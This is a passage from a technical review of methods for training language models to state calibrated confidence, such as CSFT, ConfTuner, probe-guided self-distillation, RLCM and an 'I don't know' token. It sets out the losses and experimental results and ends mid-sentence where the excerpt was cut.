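One way to avoid training on wrong answers is to leave the answer out of the loss. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, do this in a method they call confidence-supervised fine-tuning (CSFT). The model solves each problem ten times, and the label is its sampled accuracy. A training example contains the problem, the model's reasoning and answer, a question about its confidence, and the label. The loss is

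−Σ log *p*(confidence token) + λ Σ KL(*p* ‖ *p*₀)

The first sum covers only the tokens that express the confidence. The second covers the reasoning and the answer. In it, *p* is the current model's distribution over the next token and *p*₀ is the original model's. The KL divergence grows as these distributions differ more, so this term discourages changes to the reasoning. Jang and colleagues set λ to zero by default, because calibration and accuracy both improved without the term when the model stated its confidence after answering. Accuracy fell sharply without it when the model stated its confidence first.

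They trained on about 750 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K. On the test problems, AUROC for Llama-3.2-3B rose from 0.506 to 0.813 and ECE fell from 0.207 to 0.057. On the harder problems of MATH-500, its AUROC rose from 0.496 to 0.630. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B also improved on GSM8K, but on MATH-500 its AUROC stayed at about 0.60 while its ECE fell from 0.379 to 0.259. Its stated confidence on MATH-500 was lower after training but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

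An experiment with random labels shows that ECE can be misleading here. Llama-3.2-3B trained on random labels had an ECE of about 0.11 on GSM8K, only 0.05 higher than with real labels. Roughly two thirds of the improvement in ECE therefore came from labels that contained no information about the problem. These labels could have reduced ECE by lowering an average confidence that was too high. Jang and colleagues do not report this version's AUROC, which would show how much of the ranking depended on real labels.

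A loss applied only to the confidence tokens can also change the model's reasoning, because the same weights produce both. After CSFT, Llama-3.2-3B's GSM8K responses were 27% longer and more often included a check of the result. Accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.3% on GSM8K and from 41.2% to 56.6% on MATH-500.

Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop*, found the opposite effect on length. They interrupted four reasoning models partway through problems, had them give trial answers, and trained them to state the average probability of each answer's tokens. This label needs neither an answer key nor repeated sampling. When solving problems normally, the trained models wrote 10% to 19% fewer tokens on average, with no significant change in accuracy. Shuffled labels and other alternative targets produced smaller reductions or none. The effect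 may differ in direction because these models already reasoned at length before the training and often continued long after reaching a confident answer.

Another weakness of cross-entropy as a loss for confidence is that it treats the percentages as unrelated symbols. If the label is 70%, two models that give 70% the same probability get the same loss, even if one puts all the remaining probability on 60% and the other puts it on 0%. The loss is lowest when the model's probability for each percentage matches how often that label occurs among the cases it cannot tell apart. If 60% of those cases have the label 100% and 40% have the label 0%, the trained model would give the two percentages probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, it would state 100% for all of these cases.

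### A Brier score for confidence tokens

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, replace cross-entropy with a loss that takes the size of the error into account. It needs only a right-or-wrong label for one answer per question. The model answers and reaches the point where it has to state its confidence. Let *c*ᵢ be the confidence that token *i* stands for, and *q*ᵢ the probability the model gives that token when only confidence tokens are allowed. With *y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the tokenised Brier score is

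ℓ = Σ *q*ᵢ (*y* − *c*ᵢ)²

This is the Brier score the model would get on average if it picked its confidence at random according to its own probabilities.

Li and colleagues prove that the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the token whose value is closest to η, the true chance of being right. A token that stands for *c*ᵢ has the expected penalty of an ordinary Brier score, (*c*ᵢ − η)² + η(1 − η), which is smallest for the token closest to η. The model's expected loss is the average of these penalties, weighted by *q*ᵢ, so it reaches its minimum only when all the weight is on the smallest penalty. If η is exactly halfway between two adjacent values, their tokens tie.

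For example, take a true probability of 0.667 and confidence tokens in steps of ten. The penalties for some of the tokens are:

| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.667 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.250 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.227 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.223 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.240 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.333 |

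The expected loss is lowest when the model puts all the probability on 70%. Putting one third on 60% and two thirds on 70% makes the average confidence almost exactly right, but raises the expected loss slightly, to 0.224. Putting 0.667 on 100% and 0.333 on 0%, the split that minimizes cross-entropy on right-or-wrong labels, also gives the right average, but its expected loss is 0.444.

A model that minimises this loss would state the same confidence whether it sampled the token or picked the most probable one. The spread of its probabilities over the confidence tokens would be zero for every answer, so it would carry no information. The proof also does not guarantee that the model will give correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones, since a model that cannot distinguish them does best by always stating its average accuracy.

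Li and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which usually require combining several facts. They tested on HotpotQA and four other question sets, with these average results:

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

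ConfTuner had a better average ECE and AUROC than two earlier training methods and a method that averages the confidence from three prompts, but average accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points for Llama and 0.6 for each of the other two models. ConfTuner also needed less data than earlier training methods such as SaySelf, which sampled 100 responses to each of 90,000 questions.

The theorem describes the lowest possible loss, which training may not reach. Qwen's ECE on HotpotQA, the set it trained on, fell from 0.631 but was still 0.421 after training. The gradient may be one reason. If *f*ᵢ is the raw score that the model converts into *q*ᵢ, the derivative of the loss with respect to *f*ᵢ is *q*ᵢ[(*y* − *c*ᵢ)² − ℓ]. This derivative is close to zero when *q*ᵢ is, so a model that almost always states 90% or 100% at the start will be slow to learn to state 30%. Cross-entropy does not have this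 problem because its gradient is large when the target token is improbable.

Calibration also depended on the training questions. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on GSM8K instead of HotpotQA, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.231 rather than 0.041. The three models trained on HotpotQA had an ECE between 0.196 and 0.348 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions.

Two other comparisons are relevant to where the improvement comes from. Li and colleagues kept Llama's weights fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its final hidden state. The classifier's average AUROC was 0.656, so most of the gain from 0.592 to 0.674 was available without changing the model. They also trained Llama to rate answers written by GPT-4o. Its ratings had an average AUROC of 0.628, against 0.595 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. Llama had no access to GPT-4o's hidden states, so it must have judged the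 questions and answers from their text. A model trained on its own answers could also learn to judge them this way.

### A training set without low confidence

A good loss can't make up for a training set in which nearly every label is the same. Cacioli (2026) ran into this problem with Gemma 3 4B in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, a study with a preregistered protocol and decision rules. Before training, the model stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. A linear probe on a middle layer reached 0.837, so there was a signal to train on.

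The model answered each of 2,000 training questions ten times. Cacioli converted the number of correct answers into a confidence label, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Each training text combined the model's most frequent answer with this label, and the loss covered both. To avoid training on wrong answers, the protocol kept only questions whose most frequent answer was correct.

This filter removed almost all the low labels. Before filtering, the model had answered 963 questions correctly all ten times, 729 incorrectly all ten times, and 308 with a mix of right and wrong answers. The filter kept 1,107 questions, and 87% of them had the label 95%, so always stating 95% was close to the best the model could do on the training set. After training, AUROC was 0.509 and accuracy had fallen by 7.6 percentage points. Under the registered rules, the project was to stop.

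Cacioli then removed the filter and trained again on all 2,000 questions, including the 893 whose most frequent answer was wrong. AUROC on new trivia questions was 0.774, compared with 0.701 for a measure based on the model's token probabilities. The finding is exploratory because this change came after the first result, and it comes from one model and one training run. The paper also reports a paired estimate of the gain, 0.168 (95% interval 0.132 to 0.203), which does not match the difference of 0.220 between the two AUROC scores, though either figure is a clear improvement.

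To test whether the gain came from the labels, Cacioli trained another copy of the model on the same questions and answers but shuffled the confidence labels among the questions. If the gain came from learning the answer format, extra training on trivia or seeing more low percentages, this control should have improved too. Both copies reached a similar loss on the training set, so the control had memorised its labels about as well, but its AUROC on new questions was 0.501, about chance.

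The control shows that the link between question and label matters, but not what the model uses to predict the label. The model could be using an internal signal about its answer, or it could have learned which topics and phrasings tend to go with wrong answers, and shuffling the labels disrupts both. On MMLU, which was not part of the training, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. The control is less informative there because only 66 of its 498 responses contained an answer that the scoring program could read.

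The successful model also stated almost no confidence values other than 5% and 95%. Of its 1,000 test answers, 494 were given 5% and 498 were given 95%. The first group was right 22.3% of the time and the second 77.1%, which gives an ECE of about 0.18. Replacing 5% with 22% and 95% with 77% would remove nearly all of this error, but the model would still sort its answers into only two groups. Because 85% of the training labels were at one extreme or the other, cross-entropy did little to train the model to state values in between. More samples per question would not change the labels much, because the model got almost all of these questions either right every time or wrong every time. A probe's estimate could be a more graded label, since it can differ between two questions that the model always gets wrong.

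## Using a hidden-state probe to write the confidence labels

Xi and colleagues' method, probe-guided self-distillation (Probe-SD), fine-tunes a model to state a probe's confidence estimates. The probe scores the model's own answers, and a program writes those scores into the training texts as the stated confidence. The method requires access to the hidden states only to prepare these texts, and the finished model states its confidence without a probe. Cacioli's PT-CSFT, a parallel method, also trains on probe labels.

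### From probe score to training text

The experiments used Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, two open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. For each model, Xi and colleagues fitted a logistic probe to about 10,000 graded answers to TriviaQA questions. The probe reads the hidden state at the last token before the answer, when the reasoning is complete. Of the seven positions they tried, only this one came close to the best result in every setting.

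The model then answers each of 15,000 training questions 20 times, at a high sampling temperature so that the responses vary. The probe gives each response a probability *p*, and a program rounds 100*p* to a whole number from 1 to 100. This number replaces the confidence stated after the answer and any confidence mentioned in the reasoning.

In the York example, Qwen3-14B had also written "My confidence is around 85% because I've heard this before" in its reasoning. The program changed both this number and the final score to 66 and left everything else unchanged, including the wrong answer.

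Changing only the confidence number in a response can make it contradict the wording, such as "definitely true" next to a confidence of 35. A filter therefore checks the 20 responses to each question, starting with the one whose probe score is closest to the question's average. It rejects responses that mention several confidence values. A second language model, Gemma-4-31B, rates how well the wording fits the new score. The first response with the top rating becomes the training text for that question.

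For Qwen3-14B, this filter left the average probe score at 0.72. Ministral-3-8B's uncertain responses were long and often gave conflicting confidences, so only about 19% of those with probe scores below 0.2 passed. This raised the average score from 0.64 to 0.67, a mild form of the problem that ruined Cacioli's first training set. Xi and colleagues countered it by choosing the final 10,000 texts to restore the original mix of difficulty and of right and wrong answers. This lowered Ministral-3-8B's average ECE to 0.105, compared with 0.123 under random selection.

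The training loss is a weighted version of the ordinary fine-tuning loss:

loss = −Σ *w*ₜ log *P*(token *t* | question, earlier tokens)

For Qwen3-14B, the weight *w*ₜ is 3 for the tokens of the final score and 1 for all others. The reasoning can be hundreds of tokens long and the score only a few, so with equal weights the score would contribute very little to the loss. Ministral-3-8B's score tokens get no extra weight because the model usually writes its score twice, which has a similar effect.

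Fine-tuning starts from the base checkpoint, the model before its developers trained it to follow instructions and reason. A variant called Probe-SD-Q uses the same texts but labels each one with the average probe score over all 20 responses to the question.

### Calibration on familiar and unfamiliar questions

All the training questions came from TriviaQA. The tests used new TriviaQA questions and three other sets of factual questions: EntityQuestions, NQ-open and SimpleQA-Verified. The last two columns of the table average the results on these three sets. For comparison, the table includes models trained the same way on sampled-accuracy or agreement labels.

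| Model and labels | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | Other sets ECE | Other sets AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, original | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Sampled accuracy | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Agreement | 0.063 | 0.876 | 0.236 | 0.753 |
| Probe-SD | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Probe-SD-Q | 0.012 | 0.930 | 0.099 | 0.785 |
| Ministral-3-8B, original | 0.247 | 0.669 | 0.634 | 0.636 |
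| Sampled accuracy | 0.123 | 0.826 | 0.251 | 0.734 |
| Agreement | 0.052 | 0.809 | 0.169 | 0.722 |
| Probe-SD | 0.029 | 0.887 | 0.140 | 0.783 |
| Probe-SD-Q | 0.031 | 0.894 | 0.089 | 0.789 |

Most of the improvement comes from the new labels. When Xi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on the same kind of text with its original confidences and no extra weight on the score, ECE on the other sets was 0.522. Using probe labels instead lowered it to 0.129, and then adding the extra weight lowered it to 0.113.

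Probe-SD lowers stated confidence more on some questions than on others. On the tenth of trivia questions where the original Qwen3-14B was least confident, average stated confidence fell from 67.5% to 29.5%, still about twice the original model's accuracy there. On the tenth where the original was most confident, both models' stated confidence averaged about 99%, and the original's accuracy was 99%.

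The trained model did not retain all of the probe's information. The probe had an ECE of 0.062 and an AUROC of 0.795 on the other sets when applied directly to Qwen3-14B's hidden states. The trained model came close to that AUROC but had nearly twice the ECE. On SimpleQA-Verified, where Qwen3-14B answered only about 7% of questions correctly, Probe-SD reduced ECE from 0.661 to 0.113.

Accuracy rose slightly, from 72.9% to 74.9% on TriviaQA and from 25.8% to 27.9% on the other sets. The gain comes from starting at the base checkpoint, since accuracy did not change when Probe-SD started from the reasoning model instead. The probe's confidence labels did not cause it, because the model trained on its original confidences improved by about as much. After training from the base checkpoint, the correct answer appeared in the reasoning for 78.9% of TriviaQA responses, up from 76.4%. When it appeared,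 the final answer was right 89% of the time in both models.

### Comparison with ConfTuner

Xi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B with ConfTuner, whose loss is a Brier score on the confidence tokens. On the three other question sets, ConfTuner had a higher AUROC than Probe-SD (0.815 against 0.783) and a better Brier score (0.136 against 0.147). Its ECE was slightly worse, at 0.125.

ConfTuner's ranking advantage came mainly from SimpleQA-Verified, where its AUROC was 0.769 and Probe-SD's was 0.671. These values are uncertain because both models got fewer than 8% of the questions right. ConfTuner led by 0.018 on EntityQuestions and trailed by 0.019 on NQ-open.

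Probe-SD's lower ECE on these sets may be due to the model it started from. ConfTuner started from the reasoning model, and when Probe-SD did the same, its ECE was 0.135 and its AUROC was 0.774, both worse than ConfTuner's. On TriviaQA, this version of Probe-SD still beat ConfTuner on both measures. The comparison covers only one model and one ConfTuner run, and ConfTuner used LoRA while Probe-SD used full fine-tuning, so it does not establish which method is better calibrated on unfamiliar questions.

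The two methods differ more clearly in consistency. About 22% of ConfTuner's responses state a confidence both in the reasoning and after the answer. In 28.0% of these, the two numbers differ by more than 20 points, compared with 0.1% for Probe-SD and 0.5% for the original model. In a typical ConfTuner mismatch, the reasoning ends with a confidence of about 60% and the final score is 20. ConfTuner's loss covers only the final score, while Probe-SD trains on texts in which both numbers match. A user who reads the reasoning would notice the mismatch, but a program that collects only the final score would not.

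### Why less accurate labels trained a better model

Probe labels gave better results than sampled-accuracy labels even though they were less accurate. Xi and colleagues measured the labels' accuracy by splitting each question's 20 responses into two sets of ten. They computed labels from one set and compared them with the model's accuracy in the other, correcting for sampling noise in the second set. For Qwen3-14B, the root-mean-square error was 0.077 for sampled accuracy and 0.187 for the average probe score.

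The two kinds of label differ in how they rank the training texts and in the values they assign. Sampled accuracy gives more extreme values. It is at least 95% for 57.5% of the questions, while the average probe score is that high for 41.6%. To separate the effects of ranking and values, the researchers made two sets of hybrid labels. The first ranked the texts by sampled accuracy but used the probe's values, so the text with the highest sampled accuracy got the highest probe value, the next text got the second highest, and so on. The second kept the probe's ranking and used the sampled-accuracy values.

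| Ranking | Values | TriviaQA ECE | Other sets ECE | Other sets AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled accuracy | Sampled accuracy | 0.096 | 0.228 | 0.745 |
| Sampled accuracy | Probe | 0.047 | 0.233 | 0.751 |
| Probe | Sampled accuracy | 0.075 | 0.145 | 0.759 |
| Probe | Probe | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |

On TriviaQA, the probe's less extreme values halved the calibration error without any change in ranking, but they did not help on the other sets. On those sets, the probe's ranking alone closed 72% of the ECE gap between the sampled-accuracy model and Probe-SD, but only 37% of the AUROC gap. Ranking is therefore the main reason for the better calibration on unfamiliar questions, while the better discrimination requires both the ranking and the less extreme values.

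The hybrids' separation is imperfect because many questions have the same sampled accuracy, especially 0% or 100%, and the procedure broke these ties at random. The first hybrid therefore gave different labels to questions with the same sampled accuracy, which added some noise.

The probe's ranking helped mostly on questions the model almost never answers correctly. These were 56% of the questions in the three other sets but accounted for 92% of the difference in Brier score between the sampled-accuracy model and the hybrid with the probe's ranking. Fewer than 1% of the answers to these questions were right, but the sampled-accuracy model stated an average confidence of 29%, Probe-SD 22% and the hybrid 18%.

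Xi and colleagues' explanation for this is that the probe can only use information in the hidden state, so a model trained on the probe's labels can find the same information when it reads a question. Labels based on sampled accuracy also reflect differences between questions that the hidden state does not encode. The model can memorise these differences for its training questions but cannot recognise them in new ones.

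For example, suppose ten questions produce almost identical hidden states, and the model always gets the same seven right and the other three wrong. Labels based on sampled accuracy would be 100% for the seven and 0% for the three, while the probe would label all ten about 70%. The sampled-accuracy labels are correct, but the model has no general way to tell which questions should get which label. On new questions of this kind, cross-entropy training would make it state 100% about 70% of the time and 0% otherwise. The probe averages over these cases, so its labels train the model to state about 70%.

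Two measurements support the explanation, showing that probe labels were easier to learn. On 1,000 training questions, the correlation between stated confidence and training labels was 0.920 for Probe-SD and 0.858 for the sampled-accuracy model. On the 104 of these questions where sampled accuracy was close to zero, the sampled-accuracy model's stated confidence differed from its training labels by an average of 27 points, compared with 14 points for the two models trained with the probe's ranking.

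This does not show that the probe's labels were easier to learn because they came from the model's own hidden states. Estimates from a classifier given only the text of the question would also vary smoothly between similar questions, and might be just as easy to learn. The experiments did not test labels from such a classifier. The explanation also assumes that the base checkpoint represents questions in much the same way as the reasoning model that supplied the hidden states. Xi and colleagues call the results consistent with their account but not proof of it. They ran the hybrid experiment only on Qwen3-14B.

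The loss may also be part of the cause. ConfTuner was trained on single right-or-wrong labels, which are noisier than sampled accuracy, yet its ECE on the other sets was about half that of the sampled-accuracy model. When a model cannot tell right and wrong cases apart, ConfTuner's loss favours one intermediate value, whereas cross-entropy trains the model to reproduce the spread of labels. Training on sampled-accuracy labels with ConfTuner's loss would show how much of the probe's advantage remains.

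### Multiple-choice questions

A model can guess correctly on multiple-choice questions, so its sampled accuracy partly reflects luck. Xi and colleagues repeated the whole procedure on 40 knowledge subjects from MMLU. They shuffled the options for every training response and asked each of 1,502 test questions with the options in four different orders, so that the right option appeared once in each position. They also tested the models on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question.

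All the models trained from Qwen3-14B answered about 84% of the MMLU questions correctly. ECE was 0.023 with probe labels, 0.109 with sampled-accuracy labels and 0.085 for the original model. AUROC was 0.854 with probe labels, 0.783 with sampled-accuracy labels and 0.729 for the original model. On MMLU-Pro, ECE was 0.058 with probe labels and 0.130 with sampled-accuracy labels. One training run with Ministral-3-8B gave a similar result on MMLU, where ECE was 0.027 with probe labels and 0.113 with sampled-accuracy labels.

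Lucky guesses do not explain the difference, because sampled accuracy was again the better estimate of the model's true accuracy, with an error of 0.066 against 0.255. But the sampled-accuracy model's stated confidence was erratic, with a standard deviation of 19.8 points across repeated answers to the same prompt, compared with 8.8 for Probe-SD. Reordering the options added another 7.2 points of variation for the sampled-accuracy model and 3.6 for Probe-SD.

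On questions where the model's usual answer depended on the order of the options, the sampled-accuracy model was right 44% of the time and its stated confidence averaged 51%. Probe-SD was right 45% of the time and its stated confidence averaged 62%. As expected from the ten-question example, the sampled-accuracy model's average was closer to its actual accuracy, but its Brier score was worse across questions of intermediate difficulty because its individual confidence statements were so far from that average.

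### What the labels leave out

The probe mostly measures whether the model knows the answer to a question. It is much weaker at distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question. Xi and colleagues tested this on about 1,000 questions per model for which the ten sampled responses included both right and wrong answers. Within these questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B. Counting how often the model gave each answer did about as well, with AUROCs of 0.637 and 0.669.

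Gekhman and colleagues found a stronger signal within questions, but they trained their probe on right and wrong answers to the same question and gave it access to the answer. The probe for Probe-SD uses a hidden state from just before the answer and was trained on thousands of questions with about one answer each. It therefore had few examples from which to learn to distinguish between answers to the same question, such as Glasgow and York.

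Choosing the response with the highest probe score is therefore not much use. With 32 responses to each TriviaQA question, Qwen3-14B reached 77.8% accuracy this way, compared with 77.1% when choosing the most common answer. At least one of the 32 responses was right for 87.9% of questions.

The trained model has the same weakness. If only one answer to a question can be right, a model's confidences in its different answers should add up to no more than 100%. The total averaged 229% for the original Qwen3-14B and 138% for Probe-SD. The results for Probe-SD-Q are also consistent with this weakness. It was at least as well calibrated as Probe-SD in nearly every test, even though its labels ignore all differences between responses to the same question.

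The trained models miss misconceptions, as the probe does. On MMLU questions that each model gave the same wrong answer to under every option order, Probe-SD stated an average confidence of 69% and the sampled-accuracy model 65%, compared with 89% for the original model. Sampled accuracy gives consistent misconceptions in the training set labels close to 0%, so the labels did not cause that model's overconfidence. The model did not learn to lower its confidence enough on new misconceptions, much as Cheang and colleagues found when they trained a model to refuse after errors strongly associated with the subject.

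The method's calibration also depends on the type of question. The trivia probe's ranking carried over to MATH-500, but its probabilities did not. Although its fine-tuning included no mathematics, the Probe-SD model had an AUROC of 0.872, compared with 0.718 for the model trained on its original confidences. Its low ECE of 0.053 is weak evidence of calibration because it got 90.4% of the problems right. Xi and colleagues therefore claim calibration only for factual questions. A project that needs calibrated confidence in mathematics would have to fit a new probe to graded mathematical answers.

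### Training a probe alongside the model

Before settling on supervised fine-tuning, Xi and colleagues tried reinforcement learning. They rewarded Qwen3-14B for right answers and penalised the squared error of its stated confidence, but tuned these runs only lightly. In the longest run, of 437 steps, average confidence stayed between 91% and 93%, while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%.

One possible reason is that a model trained with reinforcement learning learns only from the confidence values that appear in its sampled responses, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. If the model states about 95% every time, it never produces a low confidence that the reward could favour.

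A probe avoids this problem because it gives every response a graded score, whatever the model writes. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses such scores in a reward that also covers the steps before the final answer. The method, RLCM, cuts off the model's reasoning at several points, has the model answer immediately four times at each one, and records the share of correct answers. The probe, a small two-layer neural network, learns to predict this share from the hidden state at the cut. It trains alongside the model, so it adapts as the hidden states change.

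The reward for a response is

*R* = *R*(answer) + λ × (mean probe score at promising points − mean probe score at unpromising points)

where *R*(answer) is +1 for a right final answer and −1 for a wrong one. A point is promising if at least half of the forced answers there are right. Suppose a response has two unpromising points with probe scores of 0.3 and 0.4, followed by two promising ones with scores of 0.7 and 0.8. The margin is 0.75 − 0.35 = 0.40. With λ = 0.1 and a right final answer, the reward is 1.04. A response with the same answer but a probe score of 0.6 at every point would get 1.00, so training would favour the first response.

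If all the points in a response are promising, the second mean counts as zero and the margin is the average probe score. If a model chose its own confidence, a reward that rises in proportion to confidence like this would teach it to report extreme values. In RLCM, the reward updates only the model. The probe learns from a separate loss, cross-entropy against the share of forced answers that are correct. This loss is a proper scoring rule and updates only the probe.

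Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on mathematics problems. They compared RLCM with a baseline that used GRPO to reward only correctness and then fitted a probe to the finished model. Over five sets of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 54.3% before training to 62.1% with GRPO and 61.8% with RLCM. Average ECE was 0.101 before training, 0.130 with GRPO and 0.091 with RLCM. RLCM kept nearly all of GRPO's accuracy gain and avoided its loss of calibration, but its calibration was only slightly better than the original model's.

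RLCM's advantage over GRPO varied between tests. On the 2025 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, ECE was 0.123 with RLCM and 0.195 with GRPO. On AMC, an easier competition, RLCM was worse, at 0.070 against 0.045. Without further training, the RLCM model had an ECE of 0.051 on programming problems, against 0.130 for the GRPO model, and the two differed by about 0.01 on logic and on science questions. Starting from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, RLCM again had the lower ECE on AIME 2025, at 0.056 against 0.132.

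Part of RLCM's advantage may come from a better probe. Its probe trained for 600 steps on the full set of training problems, while the probe for the GRPO model learned from about 10,000 points in responses to only 80 problems. A fairer comparison is between versions of the method that all train their probe alongside the model:

| Reward on the probe score | OlympiadBench ECE | AIME 2024 ECE | AIME 2025 ECE |
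|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, final answer only | 0.200 | 0.224 | 0.317 |
| Margin, final answer only | 0.126 | 0.122 | 0.201 |
| Brier, during reasoning | 0.100 | 0.064 | 0.171 |
| Margin, during reasoning (RLCM) | 0.068 | 0.061 | 0.123 |

Applying the reward during reasoning lowered ECE on all three sets, for both the margin and the Brier term. The margin also did better than the Brier term, though the difference was negligible on AIME 2024 when both were applied during reasoning. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so small differences there mean little.

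RLCM's scores were also somewhat useful for choosing between answers. When Wang and colleagues weighted each response's vote by its probe score, average accuracy rose from 73.3% with ordinary majority voting to 74.8%. For the GRPO model, it rose from 71.9% to 72.3%.

However, RLCM does not train the model to write its confidence. The scores come from the probe, which has to read the hidden states whenever someone uses the model. Turning the scores into stated confidence would take a further step, such as the relabelling in Probe-SD.

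*When Words Fall Short* (2026) describes a similar reward, which penalises the squared difference between a hidden-state estimate and the correctness of the final answer. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) rewards the model only for correctness and trains a separate four-layer network to predict correctness from the hidden states saved during the model's training. This network cannot reduce the model's accuracy, because it shares no weights with the model and does not affect the reward.

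## Losses on the token probabilities themselves

A language model computes a probability distribution for every token it outputs, so it can express confidence through that distribution without generating extra text. Training the distribution to do this is useful when a program reads the probabilities, but not when a user sees only the text. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) calls confidence measures based on token probabilities unsuitable for proprietary models, some of which do not expose the probabilities at all.

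The probability of one wording can also differ from the probability of the answer it expresses. Suppose a model gives "Glasgow" a probability of 0.40, "The city of Glasgow" 0.30 and "York" 0.20. The answer Glasgow then has a probability of 0.70, although no single wording has more than 0.40. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, compared multiple-choice and written answers to MMLU's exam questions. The probability of the model's chosen letter predicted correctness well, and better in stronger models, but the length-adjusted probability of a written answer generally did not predict it. Most losses on token probabilities therefore act on a token with a fixed meaning, such as an option letter, a "yes" or a special marker.

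### Training the probability of "yes"

The idea goes back to P(True) and P(IK), which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced at Anthropic in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They prompted models for P(True) but trained them to predict P(IK). The models' P(IK) predictions partly generalized to new tasks but were poorly calibrated there. P(IK) rose when the prompt contained a relevant source or a hint, so it did not depend only on the question's topic.

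Kapoor and colleagues turned P(True), the judgement of a proposed answer, into a training method. A model answers about 20,000 questions from 16 datasets, and a grader marks each answer. The training text then shows the question and the answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and offers the labels "i" for no and "ii" for yes. The loss is

−log *p*(correct label) + κ × JSD(*p*₀, *p*)

The first term is cross-entropy on the label. The second, weighted by κ, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original model's token distribution *p*₀ and the trained model's distribution *p* on the target answer's tokens. This divergence is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. The confidence is P(ii)/(P(i) + P(ii)).

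Cross-entropy works better here than on stated percentages, because the program reads the token probabilities instead of one chosen token. If a model cannot tell a group of answers apart and 70% of them are right, the loss is lowest when the model gives "ii" a probability of 0.7, which is the value the program reads.

The experiments used LoRA on six models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Averaged over these models, the divergence term lowered ECE from 0.299 to 0.108, while AUROC rose only from 0.702 to 0.716. Training on about 1,000 graded answers worked almost as well as training on 20,000. A classifier on the frozen final-layer hidden state beat the untrained baselines on multiple-choice questions, but beating them on written answers required changing the model's weights. A classifier on a middle layer might have done better, since Kale's best-calibrated probes usually read one.

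Kapoor and colleagues also tested the method on 62 easy programming problems, although the training set contained no programming. For Mistral 7B, AUROC rose from 0.662 with prompting to 0.851 with training, and ECE fell from 0.702 to 0.214. LLaMA-2 7B's AUROC rose from 0.569 to 0.800, but it solved only two problems, so that increase is weak evidence. ECE got slightly worse for LLaMA-2 7B and for Mistral's instruction-tuned version.

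The method leaves ordinary answers unchanged because the original model writes them and the LoRA weights are used only for the confidence question. This requires a second pass with different weights. Models trained this way can also rate other models' answers, so a good AUROC does not prove that the estimate draws on the model's own state.

In a user study, 181 participants agreed with the model more often when the interface showed a high trained confidence, and they largely ignored random confidences. The trained confidences mainly helped the weakest participants and did little for average accuracy.

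*Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of loss to a small encoder that never writes text. The encoder reads a document, such as a court notice, and returns probabilities for yes/no questions and lists of options. For yes/no questions, the loss adds a Brier score to cross-entropy. Cross-entropy gives a strong gradient when the model is confidently wrong, while the Brier score is bounded, which limits the influence of mislabelled examples.

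The label words matter too. Antunes and colleagues cite a comparison in which swapping the criteria attached to "yes" and "no" changed about half the answers of Jev, a commercial decision model, but at most 6.5% of those from fine-tuned decision models. The probability of "yes" can therefore partly reflect the word itself, which is a reason to prefer neutral labels such as "i" and "ii".

### An added "I don't know" token

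Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, add an "I don't know" token to the vocabulary and train the model to give that token probability wherever its prediction is wrong. The method continues pretraining on ordinary text, where the next token serves as the right answer, so it needs no questions or graded answers.

At each position, let *p*(gold) be the probability of the token that actually follows and *p*(max) the highest probability the model gives any token. The share of the target that moves to the new token is

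λ = Π × (1 − *p*(gold)/*p*(max)), with Π = ½

The loss is cross-entropy against a target that puts 1 − λ on the gold token and λ on a new "I don't know" token. Suppose the text reads "Paris is the capital of France", and after "of" the model gives "Germany" a probability of 0.5 and "France" 0.2. Then λ = ½ × (1 − 0.2/0.5) = 0.3, so the target is 0.7 on "France" and 0.3 on "I don't know". When the gold token is the model's top choice, λ is zero, and a further term, −log(1 − *p*(I don't know)), penalises any probability on "I don't know".

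Since λ never exceeds one half, the target in a single training example never gives the new token more probability than the gold token. The new token can still become the most probable prediction across many examples. If the model cannot predict which of twenty names comes next, the gold share of the target is spread over twenty tokens, while the λ share always goes to the new token.

Cohen and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on a billion tokens. They compared it with the original model under two other ways of declining. A threshold rejected answers whose first token had a low probability. Semantic entropy sampled several answers, grouped them by meaning and declined if no group held a majority. The precision and recall they report imply these shares of all questions:

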